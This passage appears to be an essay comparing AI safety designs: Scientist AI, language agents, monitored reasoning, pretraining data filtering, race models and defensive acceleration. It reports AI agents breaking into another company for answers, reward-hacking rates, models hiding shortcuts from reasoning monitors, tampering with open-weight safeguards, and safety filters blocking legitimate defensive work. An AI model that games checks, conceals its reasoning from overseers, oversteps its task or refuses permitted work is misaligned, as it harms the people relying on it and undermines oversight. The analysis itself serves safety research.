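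Several critics doubt that a predictor can avoid influencing the world. Suppose depositors ask one whether their bank will fail this week. If it answers 90%, they withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it answers 2%, they leave their money in and the bank probably survives. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor scored on real outcomes could lower its error by choosing among self-fulfilling answers, and proposes reporting a set of values instead. Bengio's training rule removes the worrying incentive to choose among such answers, but the answer still affects what the depositors do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classifies a question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose only actions are texts.

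Bengio also wants to use the Predictor to watch over other companies' agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) includes proofs that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. It also raises the question of why anyone would keep the untrusted system, since a guardrail has to be about as intelligent as the system it guards and could be used instead. One answer is that somebody else has already built the untrusted system. Another is that people want AI that can carry out tasks, while a predictor can only make predictions.

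That second answer is the hardest for LawZero to deal with. Bengio and colleagues would supply any agency through separate code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking each action. But their proof covers only the Predictor's hidden goals. It does not cover larger agents built on top of the Predictor, which LawZero is now researching, or a person who deliberately uses an honest Predictor to cause harm. According to *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, the proposal "fails to think through the consequences of success". One consequence would be that anyone who got hold of the Predictor would have a very good source of true answers.

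### Agents whose plans are in plain English

Aguirre and Bengio both distrust agents, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that one kind of agent is the safer design. A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its own beliefs, goals and plans in files, as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which researchers in 2023 gave each inhabitant a written backstory. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

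The argument has four premises:

- P1. The harder it is to give AGI the goals its makers intend, the likelier it is that people lose control of one and suffer a catastrophe.
- P2. Three things make it hard. Designers reward the wrong behaviour, systems learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can see why a system acts as it does.
- P3. Language agents greatly reduce all three problems.
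- P4. If anyone can build AGI at all, they can build it as a language agent, and developers will have good reasons to.

So the spread of language agents should make such a catastrophe much less likely.

The argument depends mostly on P3. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over. You can tell a language agent in English to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and it won't treat a flipped brick as success. In another experiment, an AI that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect far more keys than it needed. A language agent can infer that keys are only for opening chests. Anyone can also see why a language agent acts by opening the file that contains its plan.

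To quantify this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduced an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith in two ways. Each probability below assumes that AGI exists and that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that performs as well | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
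| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The result is 5 to 200 times lower than Carlsmith's, with a tenfold reduction suggested as a rough guide. Because the estimate multiplies four numbers, modest optimism about three of them lowers the result substantially, and a mistake that affected all three would compound in the same way.

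P4 has held up well, because the leading systems now are agents built around language models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped developers would choose between language agents and reinforcement learning, but developers combined them. They put the language model through long reinforcement training and then built the agent around it, and the old problem of rewarding the wrong behaviour came back inside the model. In July, the agents at OpenAI had a task that anyone could read, and they still broke into another company to get the answers.

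Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems, measured *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates across 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since language models can differ this much, stating goals in plain language evidently isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Gray Swan blames training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes its explanation that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. Even an agent that cheated on only 0.8% of its chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances.

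Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated the objection that the language model might have goals of its own. They answered that nobody tells the model its text is driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead, and that it could carry out a long scheme only by writing the scheme into a memory file that people can read. Later evidence weakens the first answer, because some models write that they suspect they are being tested, which shows they have some idea of their circumstances. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that six OpenAI models did this in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined.

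The point about the memory file still holds for an agent built on any model, provided the sentences in the file are the agent's real plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also exclude malicious people from their argument at the start. This matters because they expect language agents to win customers by being easy to instruct in English, which would make them easy for criminals to instruct too.

### Reasoning that people can read

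Today's leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, and companies use other programs to check it for signs of trouble. Like language agents, these models are already in wide use.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind trusts a model's written reasoning up to a point. On an easy question, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, so the text may have little to do with the answer. On a hard one, the model can't reach the answer without writing down the intermediate steps, so a monitor can see them. Shah and Farquhar call this the *necessity argument*, and in their experiments, models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks. The argument doesn't guarantee that people will understand the steps, but they usually can, because models learn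 to write from human text.

A model's written reasoning can reveal problems that its actions don't. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's Argon model rejecting the idea of hijacking a compiler (the program that turns code into software) because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision alone would have looked like good behaviour, but the model's stated reason was fear of exposure.

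But the reasoning a model writes out leaves things out. In an April 2025 Anthropic test reported by Exame, researchers slipped models a hint about the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The models may not have needed to write out their working for these questions, so the results don't refute the necessity argument.

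A result from Britain's AISI is more troubling. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only a record of the actions, and 51% when it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison used, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped. Perhaps the explanations swayed the monitor. AISI also warns that models from one family may share blind spots.

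#### Google's accident

Google discovered by accident how easily a model's reasoning can stop being informative. It announced the Argon model's safety results in October 2026 in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an earlier small training run, not part of any model on sale, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces the figures. Over the course of training, the frequency of hacking-related terms, used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

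If the 26% rise is a fair count of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there are 126 by the end. The model mentions about 89 of the first 100 but only about 80 of the 126, so the number it doesn't mention rises from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

The model could improve its score under the penalty by either not taking shortcuts or not writing about them. Shortcuts still earned rewards, so it was easier to stop writing about them, and training finds easy ways to raise a score even when nobody at Google wants concealment and the model doesn't plan it. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the concealment.

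The training damaged the readable reasoning that people would have used to check the model. Most safety equipment gives some sign when it fails, but this damage looked like progress. Google found it only because someone compared the reasoning with what the solutions did. Readable reasoning is a by-product of learning from human text and of needing to work step by step, not a feature anyone built in, so it lasts only while there is no pressure against it.

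Google says it avoids training against its monitors for this reason, but a model's reasoning can become less revealing in other ways. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in which penalties applied only to the final answer could have this effect. Safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so rewarding the answers also reinforces the reasoning that came before them. Developers may also change how a model thinks. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written sequence.

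Greater ability can have the same effect, because as models improve, tasks that once required written working become easy enough to do without it. Thezvi reads Google's results as showing that Argon can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. Shah and Farquhar are already planning for the loss of readable reasoning, and would then fall back on restricting and watching what models do.

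### Whether "least dangerous" has a meaning

| Design | What it changes | Danger it lowers most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Autonomy and breadth | Loss of control | A new harness can add the autonomy back |
| Scientist AI | Pursuit of goals | Loss of control | Assumptions untested, and the proof stops short of agents |
| Language agents | Readability of goals and plans | Loss of control | Reward training can teach the model to cheat |
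| Monitored reasoning | Readability | Both, while somebody is monitoring | Training can destroy it unnoticed |

No row in the table is mainly about misuse, and some designs that reduce loss of control make misuse easier. Bengio's Predictor, for example, has no aims that could turn it against anyone. But it also has no scruples, and its guardrail is separate code that a thief who took the weights could leave behind. If an assistant instead refuses to help with weapons because its training has given it something like scruples, those refusals are in its weights, and a thief would have to train them out. But a system that acts on its own view of what is right can have the wrong view, or apply the right one with disastrous results.

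Aguirre places AI designs on a scale from *obedient* AI, which does what its user wants, to *sovereign* AI, which acts on its own goals for the general good. He thinks obedient and passive systems tend to be more predictable.

Some invented numbers show how the comparison can turn around. Say that each holder of a Predictor has a 0.01% yearly risk of losing control of it disastrously, and that a malicious holder also has a 5% chance of causing a disaster on purpose. For the assistant, make the figures 0.1% and 1%. If a fraction *f* of the holders are malicious, the average yearly risk per holder is roughly

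Predictor: 0.01% + 5% × *f*

A: 0.1% + 1% × *f*

The two designs are equally risky when *f*, the share of holders who are malicious, is 2.25%. Among vetted laboratories, where perhaps one holder in 1,000 is malicious, the Predictor's risk is 0.015% and the assistant's is 0.101%. With the same designs but one malicious holder in 20, the Predictor's risk is 0.26% and the assistant's is 0.15%.

The ranking also depends on how capable the systems are. A Predictor that knows no more chemistry than a textbook adds almost nothing to a poisoner's chances, so its 5% shrinks towards zero and it becomes the better choice for everyone. The ranking also depends on which harms count. Somebody who worries only about extinction may put nearly all the weight on loss of control, while a police force would probably worry more about fraud and poison. "Least dangerous" is therefore only well defined for a particular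 user, level of capability and kind of harm. The designs compared must also be about equally useful, because otherwise a model that refuses every request would rank as least dangerous.

Schneier objects to step 4 on the grounds that nobody can build a model with a defender's hacking skills but not an attacker's. He is probably right about misuse, where the skill itself is the danger. But two models with identical skill can differ in whether they stay inside a test environment, leave a readable record, and stop when told. The damage in July came from agents that did things nobody had asked for, and a better design might have prevented that without making them worse at hacking.

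Some comparisons between designs also have the same result whoever the user is. A model that hides its shortcuts because of a misapplied penalty is worse for both its developer and the public than the same model without the penalty, and only people with something to hide from a monitor might prefer it. So step 4 is true and gives designers some mistakes to avoid, but it doesn't give them a single best design. The best design depends on who will hold the system, and as a capability gets cheaper, a design that suited a few vetted laboratories can end up with holders it was never meant for.

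## Whether safer designs help when others can choose otherwise

If AI has spread so far that nobody controls who has it, then nobody controls which designs people use either. This is a problem for step 5 of the "genie" argument, which advises building the least dangerous kind of AI. A company that knows which design is best and builds a readable, correctable model still cannot make a rival, a government or a criminal do the same.

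OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in the summer of 2025, when it delayed publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss and trained the model to do malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous other people could make it. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may have been right to think their models safe. But if OpenAI had found something alarming and withheld gpt-oss, people who wanted a model of that ability would have had to wait only a few weeks.

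Step 5 can still hold when some people choose less safe designs, because it requires only that the people who choose safer ones reduce the total danger.

### What partial adoption achieves

In the earlier example, 100 holders each pose a 1% yearly risk, which adds up to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe a year. If 90 of them adopt a design that is ten times safer, each of those 90 poses a 0.1% yearly risk, while the other ten still pose 1% each. The chance that no catastrophe occurs that year is then 0.999^90 × 0.99^10, or about 83%, so the yearly risk falls to about 17%.

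| Holders who adopt the safer design | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Share of expected catastrophes caused by the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 50 | 42% | 91% |
| 90 | 17% | 53% |
| 99 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | None |

So safer designs can do a lot of good without universal agreement, but the ten holdouts cause more than half of the remaining danger. If the other 90 made their AI perfectly safe, the yearly risk would still be 9.6%. If the ten adopted the existing design instead, the risk would be 9.5%. Once a good design exists, spreading it may therefore reduce the danger as much as perfecting it.

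The example makes step 5 look stronger than it is by treating the holdouts as typical. People who turn down a safer design are probably either more careless than average or intent on doing harm. If the ten holdouts each pose a 5% yearly risk, adoption by everyone else lowers the total risk only from 76% to 45%.

It also assumes that adopters keep the design, that using it puts them at no disadvantage, and that it has no effect on how powerful AI becomes. All three assumptions are doubtful.

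### Designs that other people can undo

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo a safer design by retraining the model or putting it in a new harness. This is already common. In a November 2025 talk, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards (Casper, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Further training for an innocent purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

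Most users don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can remove them and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. The average attacker's skill therefore matters less than whether anybody capable is willing to share. The framework is a joint work of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, so a company whose business depends on open release admits the problem.

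If nine of the 90 adopters stripped out the safer design, the yearly risk in the example would rise from 17% to 24%.

#### Safeguards meant to last

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned most of what it knows, by training it to refuse certain requests or to "unlearn" a subject. Such training mostly hides the knowledge without removing it. Casper said the best of these methods withstood a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most, where a step is one small adjustment of the model's weights. The alternative is never to teach the model the dangerous material.

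O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. They trained several models from scratch that differed mainly in their training data. For some models, an automatic filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version sent some of the suspect documents to a second program to check. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

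The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), over ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards.

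Ten thousand steps is still not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the protection would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expected the text to be the main obstacle. The harmless biology collection in their experiment, together with related data and tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. The protection comes mainly from the scarcity of experts who are willing to help, so it would be weaker against a government's weapons programme, which employs such experts.

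Other researchers have since tried to make models more ignorant of dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out the most medical documents, then used some of them once every 50 training steps to push the model towards getting medicine wrong. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the proteins of viruses from a model that learns from protein sequences and helps biologists predict what mutations do.

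| Study | Size of the largest model | What the researchers withheld | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons work | About 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as after filtering alone |
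| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (proteins) | Proteins of viruses | $47 to $79 of computing |

The token counts come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Glarou and Jaggi's twentyfold gain is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of what their model was trained on. The effect of size is more encouraging. Undoing their method took three times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone in their smallest model and 20 times as much in their largest, and Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models took more retraining to restore. If that trend continued, tampering with a frontier model might take a great deal of retraining. But Z.ai already publishes models with a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the table, and the trend may not hold at that size.

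#### What filtering cannot cover

A model can also use information missing from its training data if it is given that information later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An agent that can search the web can find much of what its developer withheld, though a person could look up the same pages. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text helped against supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood every mix of attacks.

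Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It does little about dispositions, such as willingness to write abuse, which a model can pick up without any particular facts. They treat hacking as an open problem, for much the same reason as Schneier, so filtering remains unproven in the field where open models are already most worrying. A developer could filter out everything about security holes, but the resulting model would be bad at programming, and programmers are among the developer's best customers.

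Casper supports continued work on safer designs because he thinks powerful open-weight models are coming whatever safety researchers say. He also values these models because they spread power more widely and let outsiders study AI. He and his colleagues accept that enough retraining will undo any safeguard, so they aim to make harmful tampering "sufficiently onerous".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this aim is worth much. A heading in his *AI #179 Part 2* reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He allows that publishing such a model anyway might be reasonable, and that the level at which open models become intolerable has proved higher than he expected. But he thinks open models will probably match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within a year. People could then repair enough software in time, put up with the damage, or find a way to make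 the open models safe, but he thinks the last is impossible.

Mowshowitz and Casper agree that a determined and capable holder of a model can undo its safeguards. Mowshowitz is right about hacking, for which nobody has a lasting safeguard. Casper has the stronger case on biology, at least for now. Someone who needs an expert's help to restore the knowledge missing from a model is in much the same position as someone who needs an expert's help to make a weapon, and that need has kept most would-be poisoners from making progress. This protection lasts only until an expert publishes a restored copy of the model.

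### The safety tax

A *safety tax* is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the older term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer loses while it tests whether its AI behaves as intended.

Some safer designs have almost no drawbacks. Filtering took O'Brien and colleagues little computing and did not measurably reduce their models' ability outside biology. Other safeguards seriously hinder the people who run into them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* complains that Anthropic's Fable "seizes up" when someone asks it about biology, and similar limits got in the way of Hugging Face's staff in July.

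How much delay a developer can accept for a safer design depends on its lead. Suppose the best closed model is six months ahead of the best free one. If a safer design sets the closed model's developer back three months, the developer still has a better model than any free one. If the design sets the developer back nine months, customers can download a better model for free.

#### Why tools tend to become agents

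Of the safer designs, tools that leave decisions to people may face the greatest competitive disadvantage. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued this in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic part of his argument is that a system that only recommends must wait for somebody to read the recommendation and act, so a rival that lets its system act will be faster and cheaper. He adds that the gap widens as the system's decisions need less correction.

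He also argued that agents will be better at thinking than tools. An agent can choose what to study next, which experiment to run, how long to work on a question and when to look something up, while a tool can use only what it is given. If that is right, choosing a tool for safety also means accepting a less intelligent system, and a world of tools will not last unless something stops people from switching to agents.

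The past decade has mostly borne out Gwern's argument. Chatbots acquired search, memory and the ability to run programs, and the leading companies now sell agents. But the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied are a counterexample. They do one kind of job and choose no actions, yet the same researchers say such specialised models are driving rapid advances in biotechnology. Gwern's argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. In a narrow field with good data, a tool can compete with an agent. It can also be dangerous, since a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus is useful to someone who wants to make a more harmful one.

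#### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*, or how much they mind losing.

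Suppose all the teams know one another's skill, and the most skilful team leads the next by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below *s* − *d*, and will then expect to gain about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is worth it when

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* > *d* ÷ *e*

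The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d* ÷ *e* without tempting the runner-up. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 91% with ten. With two teams, lowering enmity to 0.1 reduces the average to about 10%. These teams correspond to companies at the frontier, not to everyone who has downloaded a model, but the result still counts against step 5. In the example of the 100 holders, adding holders raises the total risk without changing each holder's risk, whereas adding competitors to a race raises each one's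 risk as well.

The model assumes that safety always slows a team down and that the winner takes nearly everything, and later models have varied these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safety takes extra resources and slows developers down, while only those who cut corners bear the risk of doing so. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hits everyone, and the players race however large it is, because holding back doesn't protect them from a rival's disaster. The contrast suggests that developers accept the burden of safety most readily when careless developers suffer the consequences themselves, as they would if they had to pay for the damage.

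Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's abilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contrasting result from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing one risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a moderate pace. The difference probably arises because Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust their speed as they go, so they benefit from seeing what their rival does.

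### Whether safety measures raise the stakes

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, object that safety measures may be harmful even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend should refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, and the fall would then kill her instead of breaking her ankle.

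The version about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure means an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
- Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument concludes that people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present it as a puzzle, since it seems sound but hardly anyone can believe its conclusion, and they ask readers which premise to give up. They don't extend it to ordinary safety measures such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't help scalpels grow more dangerous over time.

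The example of the 100 holders fits the third premise well. With a yearly risk of 63%, the first catastrophe comes after 1.6 years on average. If 90 holders adopt the safer design, the average rises to 5.8 years, and AI will be much more powerful by then.

#### Three replies

An *optimist* denies the first premise, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, who write the code, make the rules and operate the off switch. Safety also gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage requires no such precision. And if AI's power to protect merely kept pace with its power to harm, a short lapse could still be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that failure can be ruled out, but they don't show that it is certain, as the premise claims, because a risk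 that falls quickly enough every year need not add up to certainty.

*Mitigation* targets the second premise by making each failure less damaging, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the people who make nets also make mistakes, and that later repairs can't bring back the dead. They concede, though, that a measure could be a great idea if it worked like handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she fell.

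A *holist* considers later failures as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, because it hits the town instead. They agree that everyone should still save the village, but doubt that later AI disasters are as fixed as the terrorist's plans.

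#### What the argument depends on

The climber's first fall ends her climb, and the argument needs something similar to be true of AI. To see how much depends on this, suppose that a catastrophe in the first year would do one unit of harm, that the harm doubles every year, and that at most one catastrophe happens a year. The expected harm over six years is then:

| | AI development stops after the first catastrophe | It carries on regardless |
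|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts the safer design | 2.0 units | 40 units |
| 90 of 100 holders adopt it | 5.2 units | 11 units |

If the first catastrophe stops everything, Cappelen and colleagues are right that the safer design does more harm than good. If people carry on afterwards, the safer design prevents nearly three quarters of the harm. The first result also depends on catastrophes doubling in size. If they stayed the same size, the safer design would be better in both cases.

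Astral Codex Ten provides some support for the left-hand column. It argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after one, and predicts that governments will ban open-weight models soon after the first serious attack. On that view, a small early disaster is a useful warning. The Hugging Face break-in was such a warning, and it led some in the industry to call for a slower pace, but it did not stop development. It was also far smaller than a failure as Cappelen and colleagues define it, and nobody knows what effect 10,000 deaths would have had.

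Even someone who thinks the left-hand column more likely would be reckless to act on it. Leaving out a safeguard would risk thousands of lives in the hope that politicians drew the right lesson from the disaster, when they might learn the same lesson from a well-publicised near miss. The decision would also have to be collective, because a single careful developer that dropped its safeguards would add to the danger without making anyone else stop.

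The part of the argument that applies to today's industry is about funding. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI which seems safe will attract more money and so become powerful sooner. A safety measure that reassures investors more than it reduces risk could therefore increase the overall danger.

### Protection that doesn't need everyone's agreement

In 2002, Bostrom proposed an answer to much of this, which he called *differential technological development*. He argued that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first, rather than debate the pace of technology in general.

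Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes three kinds of protective technology. *Safety technologies* make a risky technology less dangerous. *Defensive technologies* protect people from it, whoever is using it. *Substitutes* do the same job with less risk. Their leading example of a substitute is low-carbon energy. People who don't care about the climate may still buy solar panels because they are cheaper than the alternative, and a safer AI that was also the better product would spread in the same way. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which is the situation the "genie" argument describes.

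Defensive technologies are particularly useful when AI has many holders, because they also protect against people who refuse the safer design. In the earlier example of 90 adopters and ten holdouts, the yearly risk was 17%. If the 90 made their AI another ten times safer, the total would fall to 10.4%. If better defences stopped half of all catastrophes that would otherwise happen, including those caused by the holdouts, it would fall to 9.1%.

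Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this the central idea of his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He calls the approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to break into. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, because Buterin fears the disasters only slightly more than he fears one company or government holding the most powerful AI in order to protect everyone. Defences that people can own themselves reduce the need to rely on a single protector.

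Altering a model doesn't undo these defences, because nobody can strip the safeguards from somebody else's repaired browser. They also largely escape the safety tax, since people pay for protection out of self-interest. But they depend on defenders acting quickly. In October 2026 a wave of serious security holes came to light, and some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when the danger from AI hacking began to materialise. Lambert guessed that the effort to repair the internet had only accelerated, and that strained emergency responders were a sign of "the system working". That may be true for large companies, but a small clinic running ten-year-old software gets little from a repair it never installs. Defence is harder still in biology, because a pathogen has to escape only once and a vaccine has to reach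 most people.

#### Safer systems as guards

The other way to protect people from those who choose badly is to use the safer systems against the dangerous ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the closed models were reliably on people's side and the open ones were dangerous, the closed models would have a head start of about six months to warn people, prepare defences and plan, and the defenders would still have the advantage after that. It therefore considers takeover by an open model a limited threat. It considers misuse more worrying, since a criminal can do a lot of harm without defeating anybody's best AI, and acknowledges that because biological attacks are so rare, the first one AI helps with might be very large.

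According to this reply, safer designs can help even if not everyone adopts them. This requires a few holders to have the strongest systems, and those systems to be safe. Astral Codex Ten concedes that nobody currently knows how to make them safe. A defensive system with the same bad habits as the agents at OpenAI would be another danger.

The guard also has to stay ahead, which brings back the safety tax. In the race model, safety work uses up some of the leader's lead, so each month a careful developer spends making its AI trustworthy leaves that AI one month less to stand guard. Real followers may gain less than a full month, because a slower leader also slows the developers who depend on following it.

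## Withholding models that already exist

A company that wants its AI to guard against other people's AI has to keep its best model to itself for a while, because it loses its lead once everyone has the same model. Other forms of withholding are filters that block certain requests, export controls, and bans on models whose weights are already public. People who accept the "genie" argument disagree about whether any of these measures are still worth taking.

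### The case against limits

In his July essay, Schneier lists the controls he thinks are futile: pausing research, limiting a model to chosen users, controlling exports of models and chips, blocking certain kinds of answers, and requiring kill switches. He writes that most of them apply only in one country, most don't affect models that people run on their own machines, and all of them fail to account for how fast AI is developing around the world.

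Schneier also thinks these restrictions do harm, because they deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 because of the filters on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a post in which the staff said the filters "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a security hole.) Schneier expects the problem to get worse. If models keep improving, new models will attack software that older models wrote, and defenders without the newest ones will fall behind.

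An episode in June supports him. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for trusted partners, with fewer. Three days later the US government put export controls on both, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes, and every model the company tried could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, with a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the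 bypass, but if its tests are right, the government caused a shutdown of nearly three weeks to withhold a capability that was already available elsewhere.

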